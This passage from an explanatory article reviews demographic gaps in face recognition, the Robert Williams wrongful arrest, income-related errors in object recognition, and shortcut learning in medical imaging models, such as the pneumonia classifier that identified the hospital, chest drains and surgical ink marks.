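If an algorithm gives pairs of strangers in one group higher similarity scores than pairs in another, the same threshold produces more false matches in the first group. The effect can be very large because operators set thresholds far above the typical score for two strangers. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above their average. About 3 in 100,000 comparisons between strangers will produce a false match. For a group whose average score is half a standard deviation higher, the rate is 7 times as high, and for a full standard deviation it is 43 times as high.

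Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application photos, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. On the mugshots they were lowest for Black people, so judging by false negatives alone would suggest that the software worked best on Black faces.

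The size of the gap depended heavily on the algorithm. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. In searches the team ran against 1.6 million mugshots, false positives were higher for African American women. But the team could not detect a difference in false positives between groups with some algorithms, including those from the companies Idemia and NEC. NEC's was also, on many measures, the most accurate algorithm the team had evaluated, so a developer did not have to give up accuracy to treat groups equally.

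The study did not look for causes. Patrick Grother, its lead author, said in NIST's summary that the Chinese results were "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data could help. The study also objected that people had widely cited *Gender Shades* as evidence against face recognition, which it had not tested. The study itself found large gaps in matching, but they vary too much between algorithms to predict the gap in a particular product. It also used no surveillance video, which is often what police have.

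### The arrest of Robert Williams

In criminal investigations, police often use face matching without a similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, for an officer to look through. If the person isn't in the database, every face returned is wrong. Grother and colleagues wrote that differences in the algorithm's false positive rates are "immaterial" in this setting. The outcome depends on how well people judge the candidates, and studies have found that many do it poorly.

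In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters. They suspected him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The New York Times made the case public that June, and it was probably the first known wrongful arrest in the United States to follow from a false face match. The Michigan State Police had used face recognition software to compare a blurry still from the shop's security video with a collection of photographs, and the software had returned an old driver's licence photo of Williams. In their report to Detroit, the state police warned that the match was only a lead and did not give probable cause for an arrest. Detroit police then showed a six-photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams. Police held him for about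 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The software picked out a stranger who resembled the man in a poor picture, as any search of this kind may do. The police treated the resemblance as an identification. Their line-up added almost no evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his likeness to the man in the video, and the contractor had seen that man only in the same video. Checking where Williams was on the day of the theft would have given them independent evidence.

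It isn't known whether the racial gap in matching contributed. An algorithm that is worse at telling Black faces apart could put more convincing false matches on the list. But the still was so poor that an algorithm with no such gap might also have returned Williams.

Buolamwini had warned Congress about misidentifications eight months earlier. She described how software had wrongly identified a Brown University student as a suspect in the April 2019 Sri Lanka bombings, after which the student received death threats. She also cited the South Wales police, who reported that 91% of their face matches were false. A high share of false matches is to be expected, because hardly anyone in a crowd is on a watch list.

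During the racial justice protests of June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a line-up that follows directly from one.

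NIST has continued testing, and its *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, lists each one-to-one algorithm's best and worst false positive rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. Buyers can now look up a gap that outsiders had to discover in 2017. According to NIST, false positive rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and one possible cause is that a group was under-represented in training. False negatives depend much more on the quality of the photograph, and they are more likely when a photo of a dark-skinned person is underexposed. Because the results are for individual algorithms, they don't give a single figure for how far the industry has closed the gap, and an agency with an older product can't assume it is as accurate as the newest ones.

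### Household objects by income

A household's income affects what its soap looks like and where it is kept. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook (2019) measured how much such differences affect object recognition. They used Dollar Street, a photo collection whose photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The researchers dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item" and kept 20,455 photos of 117 kinds of thing, from toothbrushes to stoves.

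In February 2019, they ran the photos through services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and a smaller company, Clarifai. They also tested an academic model whose top label was correct for 78.8% of ImageNet images. For each photo, people judged whether any of a system's top five labels matched the Dollar Street label.

All six systems did worse on photos from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and for some systems the difference was larger. On average, accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher on photos from the United States than on photos from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Facebook's recognition system gave similar results by country.

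Comparisons between individual countries are rough, because the 264 homes were spread across 54 countries, an average of about five each, and photos from the same home are similar. The income result is more reliable, because each income band contained more than 2,300 photos and accuracy also rose with income among the 2,221 photos taken in India, where differences between countries could not explain the rise.

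In a photo from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month, all six systems labelled soap as food. Microsoft's labels included cheese, bread and cake. The commercial services did better on a photo of soap from a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, but only IBM's returned "soap dispenser". The others mostly named the sink, the tap or the bathroom. This suggests that the systems relied partly on background cues, which would make soap harder to recognise in a home where people wash at a basin outdoors. DeVries and colleagues gave the similar example of toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom.

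Some of the gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels things by their use, so "refrigerator" includes the pots in which poorer families keep food cool. If a service labels such a photo "pot", its answer is accurate but counted as wrong. The study also did not measure human accuracy. The annotators saw the correct label when they judged the services' answers, so the study does not show how many people from another country would have mistaken the Nepalese soap for food.

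### Where the training photos came from

ImageNet's makers, like those of most image collections, searched the web for pictures using a list of English words. To show the effect, DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for the same things in English and in Hindi, and found visibly different pictures for "wedding" and "spices". An English search will seldom find a photo tagged only in Hindi, and some household items and styles of clothing have no English name.

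"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" also used location data from Flickr to trace where the photos in ImageNet, COCO and Open Images came from. All three collections had far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for the populations of those places. A test set gathered by the same searches has the same gaps, so a model can match human accuracy on ImageNet without having to recognize many of the things in a Nepalese kitchen.

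Shreya Shankar and colleagues had raised the issue two years earlier in *No Classification without Representation* (2017), which examined the image collections ImageNet and Open Images. When they tested a classifier trained on Open Images on photos of bridegrooms from several countries, it recognized those from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. They thought the trouble began when other people adopted the collections for new uses, and they did not blame the makers, who had built them for specific purposes.

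These results don't prove that the origin of the photos caused the gap in accuracy. The commercial services' training data is secret, and DeVries and colleagues did not retrain a model on a more balanced collection to see whether the gap closed. The academic model, which was trained only on public images, did show the same pattern as the commercial ones. DeVries and colleagues suggested sampling images more evenly by geography and training in several languages, but thought models would also have to learn new kinds of object from only a few examples.

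Later researchers have tried to find out which differences matter. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photos with typical examples of each object and marked which of sixteen factors set them apart. The typical examples were those a standard CNN had classified correctly with the highest confidence, so the comparison shows how a photo differs from what such a model handles best. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) turned from objects to rooms, using 1,193 photos of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, and again reported socioeconomic bias.

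*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) used GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to describe what each of Dollar Street's 270 categories is for, and added the ordinary name of the object in each photo. A straw mat that Dollar Street had labelled "bed" now has the name "straw mat" and the description "object used for sleeping". With both labels, researchers can tell whether a model fails to recognize the mat or recognizes it but doesn't count it as a bed. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2019 test on the commercial models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the income gap remains.

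## A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Companies that sold face and object recognition kept their training images secret, so outsiders could measure the errors but had to guess at the causes. Errors on chest X-rays were easier to investigate, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had published more than 100,000 labelled X-rays that anyone could use to train a model. CheXNet's developers had used this collection for both training and testing, and claimed that their model detected pneumonia better than radiologists.

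Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.931 on an internal test. Much of its lead over their other models arose because pneumonia was far more common at one of the two hospitals in that test, and the hospital could be identified from the X-ray.

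### Three sources of X-rays

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three sources, and the patients differed in more than where they lived.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Average age | X-rays labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63 | 34.2% |
| NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 50 | 1.0% |

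Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which technicians bring to patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The Indiana patients were all outpatients.

All the labels came from radiologists' written reports, but each source produced them differently. In Indiana, people read the reports and assigned the labels, while the NIH used a program with hand-written rules. Zech and colleagues labelled 405 of the Mount Sinai reports themselves and trained a program on them to label the rest. That program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which helps explain Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2%.

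The team trained three models with the same CNN design as CheXNet, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used 70% of the patients for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept every Indiana X-ray for external testing. The table gives each model's AUC for pneumonia.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
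| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons between internal and external tests, the external score was clearly lower: the NIH model at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model at the NIH, and the pooled model in Indiana. The two single-source models also scored lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but the differences could be due to chance.

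### What the hospital alone is worth

The pooled model reached an AUC of 0.931 on the two test sets combined, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on them separately. The combined score can be higher than both because the AUC compares cases with non-cases in pairs, and combining the test sets adds pairs with one patient from each hospital. Those pairs are easy for any model that can tell the hospitals apart.

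Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC follows from the size of the test sets and the two pneumonia rates:

- Mount Sinai supplied 8,388 test images. At 34.2%, that makes about 2,869 cases and 5,519 non-cases.
- The NIH supplied 22,062. At 1.2%, that makes about 265 cases and 21,797 non-cases.
- Mount Sinai therefore accounts for 91.5% of all cases (2,869 of 3,134) but only 20.2% of all non-cases (5,519 of 27,316).

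Multiplying these shares gives the frequency of each kind of pair. A pair from the same hospital is a tie, which counts as half.

| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Share of pairs | Score from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 0.5 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | 0.5 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 |

The AUC is 0.730 plus half of 0.252, or about 0.857. If $a$ is Mount Sinai's share of the cases and $b$ its share of the non-cases, the sum simplifies to

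$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

If the pneumonia rates were equal, $a$ would equal $b$ and knowing the hospital would not help predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for the same ranking. The value calculated here is slightly lower because it uses the 34.2% rate for the whole Mount Sinai collection. Their results imply a rate of about 35.8% in the test set, which raises the calculated value to 0.860.

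Replacing the two ties in the table with the pooled model's actual AUCs within each hospital, 0.805 and 0.733, raises the total from 0.857 to 0.929, just below the reported 0.931. So a model that sorted patients perfectly by hospital, and detected pneumonia only as well as the within-hospital scores suggest, would do about as well as this one did.

The shortcut doesn't account for every mixed pair that the pooled model ranked correctly. The Mount Sinai model was trained without NIH images, so it could not have learned which hospital had more pneumonia. Its pooled AUC of 0.862 implies that it still ranked about 89% of the mixed pairs correctly, compared with 98% for the pooled model. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and some of that was presumably visible in their chest X-rays.

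Recognising the hospital does not help a doctor at Mount Sinai choose whom to treat, because all the patients are there. Using the hospital as a clue could be defended on the grounds that doctors rightly consider how common a disease is among their patients, but the model had not learned a pneumonia rate for Indiana.

### Metal tokens and inverted colours

The team trained a separate CNN solely to identify where an X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%).

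One clue to the hospital was a small metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the picture, to mark the left or right side of the body. These tokens often looked different from one hospital to another. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output, highlighted them.

Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. The team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 squares and measured how strongly each square indicated that the image came from the NIH. On average, about 36 squares per image did so with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such squares. The squares aren't fully independent, because the network's signal for each one also draws on the surrounding image. Still, the result suggests that signs of the source were present almost everywhere in the images, perhaps because hospitals took, processed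 or compressed them differently.

Training a model on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't remove such clues either. Another CNN separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers discovered why only when they looked through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air looked white.

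In this case, knowing the department barely helps predict pneumonia. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and most of the images came from the wards. By the formula above, ranking patients by department alone gives an AUC of only about 0.51. A network may identify a clue perfectly and gain almost nothing from it, so showing that a model can detect the hospital doesn't prove that it relies on that information.

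### What the pneumonia model had learned

Later writers often describe the study's findings more strongly than the original paper did. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), for example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues wrote that the model identified the hospital from cues such as a metal token and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonable predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

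The token finding came from the network the team trained to name hospitals. The team did not show that the pneumonia model relied on tokens, let alone that it relied only on them. Within a single hospital system, where knowing the hospital can't help, the pneumonia model still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. In Indiana it scored 0.815, higher than either single-source model, though the uncertainty there is large. Pooling the hospitals' data inflated the internal score, but it may also have produced a better model.

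*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post from the research team, used heatmaps to show which parts of an X-ray influenced a model trained on NIH images. On one X-ray with possible signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung, the bottom edge of the picture contributed most to a pneumonia prediction, while parts of the affected lung counted against it. On another, the model gave weight to the printed word "PORTABLE" and to the side markers. To detect enlarged hearts, it used both the heart and these labels. The post concluded that the models had learned some features specific to a hospital and others that worked elsewhere.

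A few heatmaps are weak evidence, however. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) checked heatmaps against outlines that radiologists had drawn around 520 findings. The hottest point of a CNN's heatmap fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark the finding. How plausible a heatmap looked was also only weakly related to whether the model's answer was right.

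Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very sick patients, so a model that relies on signs of a portable machine, such as the "PORTABLE" label, may also do well at new hospitals. An external test would not expose this reliance, even though the model's predictions would give doctors information they already had when they ordered the scan.

### Changing only the pneumonia rates

The comparisons between hospitals mix many differences, including age, illness, machines and labels. To isolate one of them, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. The groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below is calculated with the formula for ranking by hospital alone.

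| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Model's internal AUC | Model's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test data. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. Anyone choosing among the five models by internal AUC would have picked the one trained on the most skewed Mount Sinai group, which did worst in Indiana.

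This is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers set the link between hospital and pneumonia themselves. They kept the amount of data and the total number of cases the same, so neither can explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared whichever hospital had more of the cases. Moving cases to the NIH raised the internal score from 0.739 to 0.849, when it should have lowered the score if Mount Sinai's cases were just easier to spot.

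The rise in internal scores is more certain than the fall in Indiana. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced model's Indiana score (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps with that of the most skewed model (0.552 to 0.730). All four skewed models scored lower there than the balanced one, but they were tested on the same few cases, so the four results are not independent.

A team at the University of Michigan found that networks could similarly rely on traits of the patient. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.96, and age with an AUC above 0.90. When sex or age correlated with a diagnosis in the training images, the networks tended to use it, and they did poorly on test patients for whom the correlation was absent. The team found that a simple form of transfer learning,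 which reuses what a network has learned from other data, was effective at preventing this.

### Thirty-nine cases in Indiana

Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had a pneumonia label. The pooled model's measured AUC there was 0.815, but its true AUC could plausibly have been from 0.745 to 0.885. Having so few cases also makes real declines hard to detect, so the two comparisons that found no clear drop in Indiana are weak evidence that those models transferred well.

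The different labelling methods are a more serious problem for the comparisons between hospitals. If Mount Sinai's program labelled an X-ray positive because a radiologist had mentioned possible pneumonia, and the NIH's program would have labelled it negative, a model trained at one would score lower at the other even if it read X-rays from both equally well. The experiment with engineered rates is less open to this objection because the labelling methods were the same in all five groups.

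The team did not fix an analysis plan in advance, and they added the hospital-only ranking after outside reviewers commented. They did not compare the models with radiologists. The models were for research only, and no hospital used them on patients.

If a hospital had used the model, doctors would probably have noticed the false alarms first. The researchers set the pooled model's threshold separately for each test so that it caught about 95% of cases. At that level, it correctly cleared 70.6% of people without pneumonia on the pooled internal test. In Indiana it cleared 23.0%, which means roughly 2,900 false alarms for 38 cases found. A real hospital might have had worse results, because it would have had to choose a threshold without knowing which patients had pneumonia.

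### Chest X-ray models at new hospitals in 2025 and 2026

More recent models often rank patients nearly as well at a new hospital as at the one that supplied their training images. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 153,255 X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on images from the NIH and Stanford. Averaged over seven labels, their AUCs were 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points below those of models trained on local images. The equivalent gaps in the 2018 study were 3.3 points at the NIH and 10.7 at Mount Sinai, though those were for pneumonia alone.

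A pneumonia model that does well on X-rays from one source may do worse on X-rays from another. In *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection*, the largest model had an AUC of 0.955 on X-rays of children from Guangzhou, but 0.746 on 1,000 images from a competition run by a North American radiology society.

A model can still rank patients well at a new hospital when its old threshold no longer works. Chapagai and colleagues trained a CNN on NIH images and tested it at Stanford, where its average AUC over eight findings was 0.824, down from 0.857. With the threshold they had tuned on NIH images, the model caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC for that finding was still above 0.82. This can happen if the model gives everyone lower scores at the new hospital. Sick patients still rank above healthy ones,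 but hardly any of them reach the old threshold.

In Hanoi, the same model's average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues thought a likely reason was the cleaner labels there, which five radiologists had agreed on. Differences in labels can therefore raise or lower a model's external score even if it reads X-rays equally well.

Models can also fail by raising more false alarms. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that models tested on one another's datasets usually kept high sensitivity but lost specificity. Measures that reflect the share of alarms that were correct fell much more than the AUC. The choice of network affected the results less than the choice of dataset.

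Removing information about the hospital from a model's internal features is one possible remedy, but it has had mixed results. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) measured how well a simple classifier could identify the hospital from a network's features. Training the network to remove this information made the hospital harder to identify but didn't reliably improve results at other hospitals. First training the network on unlabelled X-rays from two hospitals raised the AUC at a third by about 0.095.

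Commercial products show similar variation. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, a product approved for medical use in Europe, on 940 patients at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The study checked the product's results against CT scans, which show the chest in more detail. At the manufacturer's threshold, the product found 77% of visible cases of consolidation, the filling of air spaces that pneumonia often causes. About half of its consolidation alarms were false.

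Its sensitivity for consolidation ranged from 43% to 86% between hospitals, but some hospitals had few cases, so the difference could be due to chance. False alarms varied too much between hospitals for chance to explain. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 7% to 72%, partly because under 5% of patients had consolidation at one hospital and nearly 28% had it at others. All the patients had needed a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray. The share of correct alarms could therefore be lower in routine use.

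Products also perform differently on the same patients. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two products on 1,707 X-rays from one hospital. One found more fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other raised fewer false alarms for these conditions.

Tuberculosis screening has gone furthest in dealing with the threshold problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that programmes set the threshold for their own population. It reported in 2025 that six products met its standards, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*, but it did not name a universal threshold. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, estimated an AUC of 0.92 for one product, qXR, in 52,835 people in Uganda. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, qXR detected about 79% of cases.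 Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised this to 90% but produced about three times as many false alarms.

People with scores below 0.1 did not have a sputum test, so Sung and colleagues assumed for those estimates that 0.1% of this group had tuberculosis. If the true figure was 0.3%, the AUC would be 0.83. Even a very large field study can leave a product's accuracy uncertain if only the people the product flags get a second test.

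A randomized trial in England has tested whether such software helps patients sooner. UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reported results from 93,326 X-rays at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts. The software moved suspicious images up the queue, and the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the software and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers blamed the lack of a clear improvement on delays after the report, such as waits for scans and appointments.

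The software and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of the X-rays. It isn't clear from that figure which of them was right, but in 53 patients who turned out to have cancer, the software had flagged an X-ray on which the radiologist reported nothing abnormal. In June 2026, the government announced £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). False alarms varied so much between four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria that each trust would do well to measure them on its own patients first.

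## Chest drains, skin markings and COVID-19 X-rays

If a model relies on recognising the hospital an image came from, testing it at a new hospital can expose the problem, because that clue is gone. Such a test may miss other shortcuts. A tube in a patient's chest or a pen mark beside a mole means much the same thing in every clinic, so a model that relies on one may score just as well at a new hospital. Clues to an image's source were an extreme problem in 2020, when researchers hurrying to detect COVID-19 assembled X-ray collections in which the source revealed the label.

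### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a copy of CheXNet that John Zech, the lead author of the pneumonia study, had trained on the NIH collection. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set as having a drain or not, and the team scored the model on the two groups separately.

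| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The model was worst at detecting untreated pneumothoraces, which can be life-threatening. Hospitals would most want it for these cases, since patients with a drain already have a diagnosis.

The overall score hides this because it is an average. If $w$ is the share of cases with a drain, and both groups are compared with the same non-cases, then

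$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{drain}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}.$$

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put $w$ at 80%, which would give an overall AUC of 0.91 instead of 0.87. A share of about 60% fits their results better. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share for the collection's standard test set, where 1,692 of 2,665 cases (63%) had a drain. The uncertainty about $w$ affects how much the average obscures the weak group's result, but not the gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

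An external test could easily miss the problem, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. Suppose a second hospital tests the model on its own past X-rays, and 60% of its pneumothorax patients had a drain. If the model does as well as before on patients with and without drains, its AUC will again be about 0.87, and the hospital will reasonably conclude that the model works there. It might then use the model on new arrivals in the emergency department. Hardly any of them will have a drain, so the relevant AUC is 0.77. Testing at more hospitals wouldn't help unless someone also recorded who had a drain.

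### How much of the gap comes from the drain

The gap doesn't by itself prove that the model was using drains. Radiologists often miss small, untreated pneumothoraces because they are faint, so any reader would probably do worse on them. They are also the smaller group, and having fewer training examples can lower accuracy even without a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed this by removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training set of a benchmark of everyday images. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

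*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence on drains. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women, and the proportion of patients with drains also differed between the sexes. The 2024 study trained and tested classifiers on Stanford's CheXpert collection, first with its natural mix of drains and then with drains balanced. The gap between the sexes was significant with the natural mix (p < 0.001) but not with the balanced one (p > 0.1). A non-significant gap isn't necessarily zero, but the change is hard to explain if the classifiers were ignoring the drains. Someone who had checked only for differences by sex would have found a real gap and could easily have blamed anatomy.

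One commercial product, Annalise CXR, seems to have avoided the problem. Its developer had trained it to detect 124 findings, including drains. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe aside. Its performance was not meaningfully worse on patients without drains, since the team could rule out a drop in AUC of more than 0.05, the threshold it had set in advance.

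Seah and colleagues credited the detailed labels. Consistent with this, performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, the only group they examined that had no label of its own in training, though a pneumothorax is harder to see in those patients anyway. They didn't train a comparison model without the extra labels, so the product may instead have been good enough at detecting pneumothorax not to need the drain. Several of the researchers, including Seah, worked for the developer, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. But Oakden-Rayner was also an author, and the result shows that a model can score well on untreated patients.

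### Finding a group that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called cases like this "hidden stratification", where one label covers several kinds of patient and the data doesn't record which is which. They compared three ways to look for these groups.

The most direct method is to list the important groups in advance and label the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner's team did this for a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This method misses groups that nobody thought to list. Reading through the model's errors, as Oakden-Rayner did with the chest drains, can reveal unexpected groups, but only if the reader recognises what the errors have in common, and a rare group may appear too seldom for anyone to notice.

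The third method is automatic. A program sorted all the pneumothorax cases in the test set into clusters according to the network's internal features, without any information about drains. Drains were visible in 17% of the X-rays in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. However, on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the same program could not separate worn joints or metal implants from the rest, even though the model's accuracy on them was very different (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.98).

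Clustering is also less effective at finding errors caused by how a machine took the picture. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation in their inputs. Differences between scanners may therefore be faint in the features used for clustering, although they still cause errors. Hospital records often don't help either, since they may not include the relevant image property.

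### Pen marks on moles

The clearest way to test whether a model uses a cue is to add the cue to the same patient and change nothing else. Doctors can do this with ink on skin, but not with chest drains, which they can't insert just for an experiment. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may contain ink more often than pictures of harmless moles.

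Winkler and colleagues, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested a CNN already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) close up, with and without ink from a surgical marker. They then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures and ran the classifier on all three sets. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

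| Pictures of the same lesions | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC fell only slightly, because the ink raised the scores of melanomas and harmless moles alike. Most melanomas still ranked above most moles, but more than half of the moles now scored above the threshold for an alarm.

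This is stronger evidence than the drain study offers, because the lesions were the same each time and so can't explain the difference. Winkler and colleagues suggested that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images, but they hadn't shown this, and the experiment doesn't depend on it. The experiment included only 23 melanomas, too few to show much about whether ink changes how many cancers the classifier catches. Oddly, the cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than the pictures that never had ink. Perhaps other things around the lesion also misled the classifier, or it did better when the lesion filled more of the frame.

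Of the failures in this section, the one involving skin markings came closest to affecting patients, because clinics could already buy the classifier. But the evidence comes from an experiment, which doesn't show how often doctors ran the classifier on inked moles. The advice to users was to take the picture before drawing on the skin.

### What is known about the rulers

The ruler example is more famous than the ink example, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Dermatologists tend to put a ruler beside a lesion that worries them. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) remarked that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, and that rulers had been more common beside the malignant lesions in their data. Kuprel and some of the others had worked on the 2017 study that compared a CNN with dermatologists.

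Narla and colleagues made the remark about rulers in a three-page reply to letters, and they gave no error rates for pictures with and without rulers. The remark is believable because they knew the system well, and the ink experiment makes it more believable. But it doesn't show how much of the classifier's accuracy depended on rulers, so it doesn't prove that the 2017 classifier was really a ruler detector, as people often claim when they retell it. Without rulers in the pictures, the 2017 comparison with dermatologists might have come out almost the same or quite differently.

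Besides rulers and ink, skin image collections contain dark corners, gel bubbles, colour charts and hairs. Any of these could become a shortcut if it appeared more often with one diagnosis.

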